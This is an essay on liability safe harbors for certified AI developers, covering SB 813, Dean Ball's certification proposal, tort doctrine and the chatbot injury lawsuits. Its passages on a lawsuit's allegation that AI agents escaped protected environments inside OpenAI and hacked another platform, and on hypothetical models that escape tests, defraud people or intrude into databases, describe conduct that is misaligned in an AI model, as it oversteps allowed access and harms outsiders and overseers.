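# Liability safe harbors for certified AI developers and what they cost injured plaintiffs

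## How certification is exchanged for protection from lawsuits

A liability safe harbor gives AI developers protection from injury lawsuits in exchange for submitting to outside inspection. A government-approved private organization checks a developer's systems or safety practices against a standard. A developer that passes is in a stronger legal position if someone injured by its system sues. Several US bills have proposed this exchange, including California's SB 813 of 2025.

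The exchange changes tort liability, the duty to pay for wrongfully injuring someone. The injured person enforces that duty through a civil lawsuit. A safe harbor protects a defendant from some or all of this liability if it meets stated conditions, and here the condition is holding a certificate. The certifier is the organization that issues the certificate, which the bills call a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) or an independent verification organization (IVO). The company seeking protection is usually the developer, which builds an AI model or application. A bill may also protect the deployer, which uses the system or offers it to others.

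The protection can be near total or fairly slight. Immunity defeats a plaintiff's claim even if she could otherwise prove it. A rebuttable presumption of due care requires the court to assume that the developer was careful unless the plaintiff produces enough evidence to the contrary. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, conceded that certification leaves some risk but argued that it would still mean less risk than the industry standard (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025).

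The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the staff analysis for the bill's April hearing, describes a hypothetical case in which a developer gets certification for a self-driving application and sells it to a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the vehicles out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill as first drafted, according to the analysis, the family could have recovered from neither company. How much the family would have given up depends on what it could claim without the bill.

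### What an injured person must prove now

Most tort law in the United States is state law. California's general rule, in *Civil Code section 1714*, is that everyone is responsible for injuries that their "want of ordinary care or skill" causes to others, except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness caused the injury. California courts make exceptions only when a statute provides one or public policy clearly supports one. The rule already applies to AI companies, and a safe harbor would be a statutory exception to it.

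The main claim under section 1714 is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the defendant owed care. Its elements are duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff must prove the facts by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that they are more likely than not true.

Duty is a question of law, so the judge decides it. The decision is usually easy when a company's own conduct physically endangers people, but harder when the immediate wrongdoer is someone else. According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, a defendant generally has no duty to protect against a third party's conduct without a special relationship to the victim or the wrongdoer. If a criminal used a language model to hurt someone, the developer's lawyers would probably start with this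 rule.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, which in most cases is what a reasonably prudent person would do in like circumstances. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, jurors in a product case weigh what the defendant knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of taking precautions. The pedestrian's family might try to show that the developer's own tests had revealed the fault and that a fix was cheap. The family would then have to prove causation, meaning that the carelessness was a substantial factor in the death, and damage, meaning the harm itself. Certification bears almost entirely on breach, because it concerns how careful the developer was and has little to do with whether the vehicle killed anyone.

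The family might also have a product liability claim, which covers injuries from defective products. For some defects this liability is strict, meaning that the plaintiff need not prove negligence. Whether an AI system counts as a product is open to argument. In the leading California case on defective design, Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a construction machine, on a slope in 1970 when his load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber struck him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts.

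The California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978) gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. A plaintiff can show that the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. The court put this burden on the manufacturer because the evidence is technical and mostly in the manufacturer's hands, a reason that applies at least as well to AI developers. Other states can be less generous. Under the test in the Third Restatement, an influential summary of tort law, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed,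 as CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a teaching text, explains.

In California, a finding that the developer took reasonable care defeats a negligence claim but not a strict liability design claim, so the design claim survives unless the safe harbor bill covers both. Misuse does not automatically excuse the manufacturer either, because the consumer-expectation test extends to products "used or misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, 2025).

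All these claims serve two purposes. They compensate injured people for losses that someone else is responsible for, and they deter carelessness by giving companies that expect to be held liable a reason to take care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis relied on both purposes when it warned against immunity. Certification might replace the deterrence, since a good certifier could make a developer more careful than the fear of lawsuits does, but it does not compensate people who are injured.

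### What a certificate would be worth without a safe harbor

A developer that met a respected safety standard could already tell the jury so. Compliance is usually evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof of it. A New Mexico jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, applies this rule to both industry customs and government rules.

A standard is normally a minimum written for ordinary situations, so a reasonable company may need to do more when the situation is unusual. California courts have therefore allowed design claims against an aircraft maker and a carmaker that had complied with federal safety regulations. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), the California Supreme Court cited both cases and observed that courts have generally not favored compliance as a defense.

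In *Ramirez* itself, however, the court ruled for the manufacturer. A mother who read only Spanish gave her infant son children's aspirin, whose English label warned of Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that some studies had linked to aspirin. He developed the disease and suffered severe brain damage. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to add a Spanish warning. Detailed federal and state rules on drug labels required warnings only in English, and the judges thought legislatures and agencies were better placed than courts to decide when a warning needs another language. So compliance can be enough when public authorities have already considered the question in dispute. Courts would have less reason to defer in this way to a private certifier's standard for a fast-changing technology.

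In strict liability cases, the manufacturer's reasonableness is not at issue. A defendant therefore cannot use industry custom to show that it acted reasonably, but it can use custom to help the jury judge whether the design was as safe as it should be, according to Justia's summary of *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, a case about a pickup truck without stability control. *The devil is in the details*, an Advocate Magazine article for trial lawyers, describes the same approach to standards from private bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories, where admissibility depends on what the party wants to prove.

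This existing rule is the baseline for judging every version of the safe harbor. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, based their opposition to SB 813 on it. They argued that if a certifier's standards are good, a developer can already persuade a court that meeting them fulfilled its duty of care, and that injured people should not lose their rights because of poor standards.

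That argument seems right about fairness in a single case, but it leaves out the developer's interest in knowing the outcome beforehand. A company that can only offer its certificate as evidence still has to pay lawyers and hand over documents, and may have to wait years for a jury to decide how much weight the certificate deserves. Developers would seek certification for the sake of certainty, and the present rule provides very little. The law also treats violation and compliance unequally. In California, proof that a defendant violated a safety statute raises a presumption of negligence, while proof of compliance usually raises no presumption of care. Even the mildest safe harbor would give certified developers that presumption.

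### Dean Ball's proposal

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who helped devise the idea, set out a full version in April 2025. It covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, drew on earlier work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who had proposed that governments license competing private regulators. (Clark is a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, which Ball's scheme would cover.)

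A legislature, preferably Congress, would first create a commission to license certifiers. Some commissioners, such as the director of the federal standards agency NIST, would serve by virtue of their office, and Congress and the president would appoint the rest. The commission would look for certifiers with technical and legal credibility and independence from industry. It would not have broad power to write its own rules. Ball wants it to license several certifiers so that they compete on cost and method.

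Developers then decide whether to join. A developer that joins must meet the safety and security standards its certifier publishes, and the certifier audits it once a year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm from other people's misuse of its models.

The word "misuse" narrows the protection considerably. The developer remains liable for ordinary corporate accidents, for breaches of statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, and for its own use of its models. Ball thinks victims should be able to sue if a model escapes from a company's test environment and defrauds them. Under the same wording, a customer injured by a model's error while using it as intended would also keep her claim. SB 813's first draft offered much broader protection, covering any claim for personal injury or property damage short of intentional misconduct.

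Protection also lapses if the developer has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care. The safe harbor therefore protects developers from liability for ordinary negligence, which is what most injured people would try to prove.

The remaining steps deal with developers that stop complying and certifiers that are negligent. A certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that stops complying. The commission periodically audits and relicenses certifiers, and it can revoke the license of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations. Every developer under that certifier then loses its safe harbor, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball means this to stop companies from flocking to the most lenient certifier, because each could lose protection because of the others' misconduct. He admits that revocation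 is blunt, but sees this as a way of reserving it for serious cases. It could also make a commission reluctant to revoke a license at all, because so many companies would be affected.

### Why Ball prefers certification to lawsuits

Ball objects to making juries the main regulators of how companies build frontier models, but he does not want to abolish tort law for AI. He thinks tort law is appropriate for companies that deploy the technology, and he values its ability to adapt to harms as they appear. He also accepts that developers must bear some of the costs their systems impose on others.

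Ball's case rests partly on the argument that AI will be a foundational technology like the telephone and electricity. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody sues the power company because a customer misused electricity, although a court can hold a utility liable when its own neglected line starts a fire. But Ball acknowledges that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country. Their protection came with compulsory oversight, whereas under his proposal a developer may decline oversight if it also forgoes the protection. The comparison holds only if the certifiers turn out to be demanding.

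Ball also worries that liability for intelligence has no natural limit. Negligence depends partly on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and since people use intelligence in everything they do, almost any harm might qualify. He imagines a world of apes where someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything the drinkers ever do. Negligence law would not make the seller liable for all of it. A plaintiff would still have to identify a reasonable precaution the seller failed to take, and a California judge deciding whether a duty exists would also consider the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community. The parable is a stronger objection to strict liability.

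Ball's argument about courts as institutions is stronger. Judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real standards for frontier AI, on whatever topic the first lawsuits happened to raise. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce little precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Plaintiffs also tend to pursue the richest defendant. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it had injured an American, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame. He expects developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to face something close to strict liability in practice, because a closed model can always have tighter safeguards. He also fears that a single bad ruling could set American companies back months in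 their competition with China.

Some of this has a precedent in the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day care providers and others unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to buy it at all. But Ball also reports that later reforms, including caps on some damages and stricter rules for scientific evidence, made the system more predictable. Injured people could still sue under those reforms, so anyone proposing a safe harbor ought to consider them as an alternative.

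Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive roughly half of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with about 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for a compensation program, but none of the seven steps in his outline creates one.

The argument for certifiers is that they act before anyone is hurt and can adopt new methods faster than a government agency, including the use of AI to test and monitor AI. Ball relies on competition among certifiers to keep their costs and complexity down, which requires enough of them to compete. But Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify, and named itself as one of them. Ball was a Fathom fellow when he wrote his paper, which discloses the affiliation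 and describes the views as his own. He later worked as an AI adviser in the White House, then returned to Fathom.

Fathom, the bill's main promoter, hoped to hold a position that the bill would create. This is not evidence of bad faith, since an organization that knows the subject well enough to propose such a law may well be among the few able to carry it out. A coalition of consumer and children's advocates doubted that anyone else in the country could meet the bill's requirements. The committee's staff also worried that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. The bill's author agreed to amendments requiring the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers, covering their boards, donors and income from certification.

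## Estimating the liability a frontier developer would be freed from

A safe harbor is valuable to a developer only if injured people could otherwise win damages from the developer. Anyone judging a bill therefore has to estimate how often plaintiffs would win and how much of the damages the developer would pay. Both estimates are rough because most of the lawsuits that could settle the legal questions are still at an early stage.

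For each kind of injury, the expected cost per case is the plaintiff's chance of winning times the average payment, plus the cost of defending the case. Multiplying that by the number of cases gives the total. For illustration, a developer might face 50 death claims, each with a 30 percent chance of success, a $10 million payment if it succeeds, and $2 million in defense costs. The expected total would be $250 million, including $100 million in defense costs.

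The estimate should include legal expenses because a safe harbor that ends cases early would save the developer that money. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that defendants in software cases can win on the law and still spend heavily before trial. Much of the burden is discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, which can cover design decisions and internal tests. A safe harbor that helps a developer only at trial would save much less.

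### The lawsuits so far

Most of the evidence comes from chatbot cases. In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge that the number of suits accusing ChatGPT of guiding people to suicide or other harm could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Many of the California cases now belong to one coordinated proceeding, which began with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but does not affect who should win.

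The claims vary more than the early cases about teenagers might suggest. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself (Fortune, 2025). Seven suits concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT drew up for tapering off her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Dean Ball's version of the safe harbor, which covers only harm from other people's misuse, would probably end the Tumbler Ridge claims. The epilepsy claim might survive, since asking a chatbot about medicine is hardly misuse.

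The most important ruling so far came on a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the plaintiff would have a legal claim if everything she alleged were true. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots and let Garcia try to prove her case, without deciding whether the company was liable. The judge also let her pursue Google for its part in developing the technology, as ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) recounts.

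Two orders from April 13, 2026, give even less indication of who would win, because neither decided whether OpenAI owed anyone damages. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit by the estate of Adams's son, although a related case was under way in state court (Daily Journal, 2026). A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May, at the request of his former girlfriend (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

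In January 2026, before Garcia's case went to trial, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her suit and four related ones, filed in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) lists these settlements among the first major batch of tort cases about general-purpose models. The settlements suggest that defendants will pay to avoid a trial, but a company may settle even a weak claim to save legal costs or avoid bad publicity. Because Garcia's case settled, no higher court will review the ruling in it.

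Social media cases are the nearest comparison for verdicts. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts holding prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts should worry chatbot companies because the plaintiffs' theories are similar, but they are weak evidence about liability for a shooting or a medication error. On December 1, 2026, the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

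### Public suits and what they pay for

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts, using the same lawyers. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about a harmful product. The states' examples of harm include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (Nagle, 2026) also describes the case as one about concealed risks.

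Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Florida brought the first such state suit in June.

These suits may cost OpenAI a great deal without compensating the people in the examples. A state that wins a consumer protection case typically collects civil penalties for itself and gets a court order requiring the company to change its conduct. It may also win restitution, but restitution usually returns what customers paid, and users of a free chatbot paid nothing. A family that has lost a child generally has to file its own lawsuit to recover damages for the death.

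A case brought by nonprofits has a similar limit because the plaintiffs want a court order rather than damages, as the title of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates. The complaint names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants.

An estimate of the liability a safe harbor would remove should leave out most of this litigation, because Ball's proposal would keep developers liable under consumer protection statutes and SB 813's first draft concerned claims for personal injury and property damage. A state attorney general could still sue a certified developer, but an injured family could not. Supporters of a safe harbor can fairly reply that public enforcement would still deter dishonesty about safety, but it would not replace the family's claim.

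### Whether a model is a product

Plaintiffs usually plead both strict liability and negligence. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, did so in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI. For strict liability, they rely on the consumer-expectation test from *Barker*, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

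That claim can succeed only if ChatGPT is a product. Software companies prefer to call their software a service, because suppliers of services are generally liable only for negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, although the first court to consider the question for a chatbot favored product liability.

Courts may not need a general answer. Under an approach Chambers describes, judges ask whether a feature works like parts of a product that the law already regulates, such as a warning, a default setting or a safeguard. This suits many chatbot plaintiffs, who complain more about a missing safeguard than about any idea the chatbot expressed. But plaintiffs may win on one feature and lose on another, which makes total liability hard to predict.

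Even a clear ruling that models are products would leave some models outside product liability, which generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of models a company uses internally, stolen models, and many open releases. According to the nonprofits' complaint, hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments inside OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI had not sold those agents to anyone, so negligence would be a more natural claim for the victim.

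Negligence is therefore the most dependable part of this liability, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current law. Certification targets the same claim. A bill that lifted only negligence liability could look modest but still remove the one claim plaintiffs can rely on, at least until courts settle whether models are products.

### Duties to people who never used the model

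In the third-party cases, much can depend on what the developer knew. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The general rule on third parties' crimes lends itself to this defense.

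The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not report her to the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If they prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but it can still argue that knowing about a danger does not create a duty to report it.

The families also allege that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. This claim faults the company for selling a dangerous product rather than for failing to control someone else, which makes a duty easier to establish. Plaintiffs in such cases have good reason to plead both theories.

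Injuries other than physical harm are harder to recover for, whoever the victim is, because negligence law imposes only narrow duties to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a consumer. The consumer could have sued a human salesman for deceit, but the AI agent is not a legal person, and the developer owed no duty to protect the consumer's money. Ramakrishnan calls such cases remedial black holes.

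In another of his hypothetical cases, which resembles the recent hacking incidents, a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters someone's database. It destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend heavily to investigate the intrusion and protect the system. Ramakrishnan finds no remedy for this in existing tort law. If he is right, such a victim would lose nothing today under a safe harbor, although it might prevent courts from creating a remedy later.

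Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He argues that developers made the agents and have already promised governments to guard against such behavior. A bank that hires a dishonest employee has a weaker connection to the fraud, yet in 2023 New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank on such facts. Ramakrishnan presents the duty as an extension of the law, so a careful estimate should give it some weight but not treat it as existing liability.

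### Proving carelessness when nobody can explain the behavior

Modern AI models learn their behavior from data, and their developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. A plaintiff does not need that explanation to prove negligence. She can try to show that the developer skipped a test, ignored a warning or released the model too soon. But she will usually need the developer's files and an expert to interpret them.

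California's AB 316, a 2025 law now in section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants, including developers, from using an AI's autonomy as a defense to civil liability. If a company's AI agent deleted a hospital's records and a patient got the wrong treatment as a result, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

AB 316 bars developers from blaming the AI as a defense, but it does not make them strictly liable for everything their systems do. The patient in this example would still have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness led to the injury. AB 316 also would not stop a developer from relying on a certificate, because that is a different defense.

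Ramakrishnan proposes to make carelessness easier for plaintiffs to prove. At present, a plaintiff must produce enough evidence of breach for a reasonable jury to find in her favor, or the judge will end the case before the jury considers it. Under his malfunction doctrine, she could meet this requirement by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could then find the developer negligent without expert testimony or other evidence of what the company did wrong, though it could also decide that the developer had been careful.

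Two existing legal doctrines resemble this rule. In many states, an obvious malfunction can be enough evidence of a product defect for a case to reach the jury. In negligence law, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") lets jurors infer carelessness from a kind of accident that does not usually happen without it. Ramakrishnan thinks AI cases need a more specific test.

He suggests two ways to recognize a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model's conduct would have been seriously unlawful if a human had done it, or whether the model violated a clear safety expectation of its user or of other people. Either test would cover a chatbot that urges a user to kill himself, or one that confirms a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to murder him.

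Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs in such extreme cases could usually find evidence of negligence anyway. He worries that the expense and uncertainty of finding it lower the value of a settlement and may discourage people from suing. He adds that independent experts may be scarce. Many outside evaluators used to work at the leading companies and may still own shares in them, and their organizations need the companies' cooperation to access models.

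A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes behave terribly even if its developer has been careful, so one terrible conversation is weaker evidence of negligence than, say, a surgical sponge left inside a patient. Ramakrishnan's basic version allows for this by leaving the decision to the jury. The objection has more force against a stricter version that would make the developer prove it had taken care.

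The malfunction doctrine would also conflict with a safe harbor. If a certificate creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took care, but a malfunction permits the jury to infer that it did not, a court would have to decide whether the malfunction alone is enough to rebut the presumption. A bill's drafters can avoid years of argument by answering that question in the text.

### Causation through the user

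Many of the injuries in these cases followed a person's decision to act, so defendants can argue that the person would have done the same thing without the chatbot. In the Raine case, OpenAI replied that Adam had shown serious risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

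The causation defense is strong against some plaintiffs but cannot defeat every claim at once. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute treats causation as a question for each case, because many factors influence a suicide. The chatbot need only have been a substantial factor in the death, so jurors can hold the developer liable even if the user was already ill. A log of hundreds of conversations may help either the plaintiff or the developer.

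In the Adams family's cases, the same conversations raise separate causal questions. The state case depends on whether ChatGPT contributed to the son's killing of his mother, and the federal case on whether it contributed to his suicide. A jury could find that it contributed to one death but not the other.

When the user is a criminal, the developer can also argue that the crime was an independent cause that relieves it of responsibility. Courts are less receptive to this argument if the risk of that crime is what made the developer's conduct negligent. A company that ignored evidence that its model helped people plan attacks would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. By contrast, a developer has little reason to expect violence when a criminal asks its model to translate an innocent-looking letter.

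An estimate should reduce the chance of winning by different amounts for different claims, depending on how hard causation is to prove. Proving it will be a serious obstacle in many suicide cases and a smaller one where the system itself acted, as when an agent sends the wrong instructions to a machine.

### Speech and platform defenses

A First Amendment defense could defeat more claims than all the factual arguments about causation. Character Technologies argued in Garcia's case that the Constitution barred all private tort claims over its chatbots' output (Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). The AEI commentary explains that if that output is protected speech, most claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. Its author believes the First Amendment does protect chatbot output.

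Judge Anne Conway, who heard Garcia's case, was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and the case settled before she could return to the question. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit over the Florida State shooting, which one victim's widow is contesting (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. It covers a website that hosts a user's post much more clearly than a company whose own model writes the harmful words. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that the statute remains a strong defense against claims that treat a service as a publisher. But some courts have allowed claims about product design or the company's own conduct to proceed, even where a third party's content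 played a part in the events.

Both defenses affect how much developers would gain from the safe harbor and how much plaintiffs would lose. If higher courts accepted the speech defense, developers would already have broad protection against claims about chatbot output and little need to earn a certificate for them. If the courts rejected it, the safe harbor would be more valuable to developers and would take more from plaintiffs. A legislature voting now would have to set the terms before knowing how the courts will rule.

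### New statutes that could raise the estimate

Legislatures could also increase developers' liability before the courts finish ruling on it. California's SB 243 of 2025 already lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. In January 2026, Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* described bills in several states that would let people sue on more grounds. A Michigan bill would let minors and their guardians seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond what compensation requires. A Florida bill would let them recover up to $10,000 per violation.

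The most ambitious proposal is the federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would settle whether AI is a product by subjecting AI developers to product liability nationwide. According to the law firm Leake Andersson's summary, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a developer could be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken "all possible care." A court could infer a design defect, without proof of a specific one, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident. This rule resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, but applies to strict liability.

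Federal policy could also move the other way. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Leake Andersson notes that the order did not address state product liability law. But uncertainty about future rules still matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for certification, so a drafter should calculate the value of a safe harbor under both stricter and looser ones.

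### Whether the developer could pay

A plaintiff can win in court and still receive little if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 article by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that a company has too little financial reason to prevent harms larger than its assets, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

A developer with $50 billion in assets that owes $10 million for one death can pay in full, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to prevent such deaths. But if its carelessness let someone use its model to start an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage, the victims could collect at most $50 billion in total, or five cents on the dollar, even if no other creditor were paid first.

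The limit also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose that this catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, and that a $20 million safeguard would halve the chance. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected damage, so society should want the developer to buy it. But the developer has only $50 billion at stake. Under strict liability, halving the risk would save it just $2.5 million, so it would not buy the safeguard.

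Negligence gives the developer a somewhat stronger incentive to buy the safeguard. A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so buying the safeguard would spare it the entire $5 million it would otherwise expect to pay. It would therefore buy a $4 million safeguard, which it would refuse under strict liability, but not the $20 million one. Ramakrishnan agrees that the problem is probably less severe under negligence, but he still considers it serious because lawsuits are costly and courts make mistakes.

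Protection from catastrophe claims is worth only $5 million a year to this developer before the event, so it is a weak incentive to seek certification. If the catastrophe happens, the same protection costs the victims $50 billion. Protection from ordinary injury claims could be a much stronger incentive, because the developer expects to pay those claims in full.

Insurance can increase the sum available to victims, but only within the policy's terms. A coverage limit caps what the insurer pays, and exclusions rule out some kinds of claims. Under some policies, legal defense costs count toward the limit, which leaves less for victims. The Law360 article on state bills advised insurance underwriters to consider adding AI-specific terms to their policies, which could narrow coverage and raise prices. Shavell's analysis implies that a company with few assets relative to the harm it could cause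 has little reason to insure fully, since part of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid itself.

A legislature should ask developers for their insurance policies, including the exclusions and total limits, before assuming that insurers will pay. Company filings are a less direct guide. Public companies must disclose material lawsuits and risks, but under American accounting rules they record an expected loss only when it is probable and they can reasonably estimate the amount. A developer could therefore face a large liability without having set aside any money for it. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap in coverage for ordinary injuries, but it could do little to cover a trillion-dollar loss.

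The AI LEAD Act would give victims another defendant. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a company that deployed the system could have to pay in its place. That would help a victim if the deployer were a large bank, but much less if it were a small shop using an AI customer service agent.

### The limits Ramakrishnan finds in tort law

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best foundation for AI liability, but that liability is not enough, partly because a developer can become insolvent. A developer that has caused a ruinous harm may have years before a court orders it to pay. With little left to lose, it could take greater risks in the meantime in the hope of earning enough to survive. He worries that such a developer would race even faster to build more powerful AI.

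Ramakrishnan's other reason is that liability can discourage the leading companies from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. These companies have much of the expertise needed to discover what their models might do, but a study that reveals a danger may later be used as evidence against them. He considers this especially harmful because some of the gravest risks are still poorly understood.

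Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could use liability to correct the problem. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would owe additional damages if it had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or if it had not hired competent, independent auditors. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such auditors. These rules would encourage outside inspection by increasing liability for developers that refuse it, whereas a safe harbor reduces liability for those that accept. Injured people would keep all their rights under his proposal and might gain some.

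He doubts that even these rules would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with officials or independent private firms checking their work. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool, but he changed his mind because dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge. Supporters of certification can cite his article in favor of expert private inspection, but it gives less support for making inspection voluntary or for having injured people give up claims in exchange for it.

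### How the exchange depends on the threat of lawsuits

Under a voluntary safe harbor, the more often plaintiffs would otherwise win, the more reason developers have to seek certification and the more injured people lose when it takes effect. If plaintiffs would seldom win, developers have little reason to accept inspection in return for protection. Better drafting cannot remove this tradeoff, because the liability a developer avoids is money it would have owed to the people it injured.

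Anton Leicht shares much of Ball's preference for private governance but makes a related objection in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*. He thinks a developer that believes it is close to transformative technology might not join the system, because it would expect the technology to change the world so much that future lawsuits no longer mattered. The system could then leave out a developer when inspection was most important.

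Leicht's main criticism is that Ball's proposal would give supporters of certification a reason to keep liability law as it is. Ball describes the tort system as arbitrary and harmful to innovation, but his proposal depends on developers fearing it. Leicht thinks politicians might otherwise find reasons to improve the law. Companies working on the next new technology, which may have no certification system of its own, would remain exposed to rules that Ball himself considers bad.

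This concern is more serious if much of the present liability is unreasonable. If the main cases end in sensible verdicts, developers may want certificates simply because trials are expensive, and nobody would need to preserve a bad law to attract them. But certifiers would still have a conflict of interest, because their income depends on developers wanting protection. Any reform that made lawsuits more predictable for every defendant would make their certificates less valuable.

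## Choosing how strong the protection is

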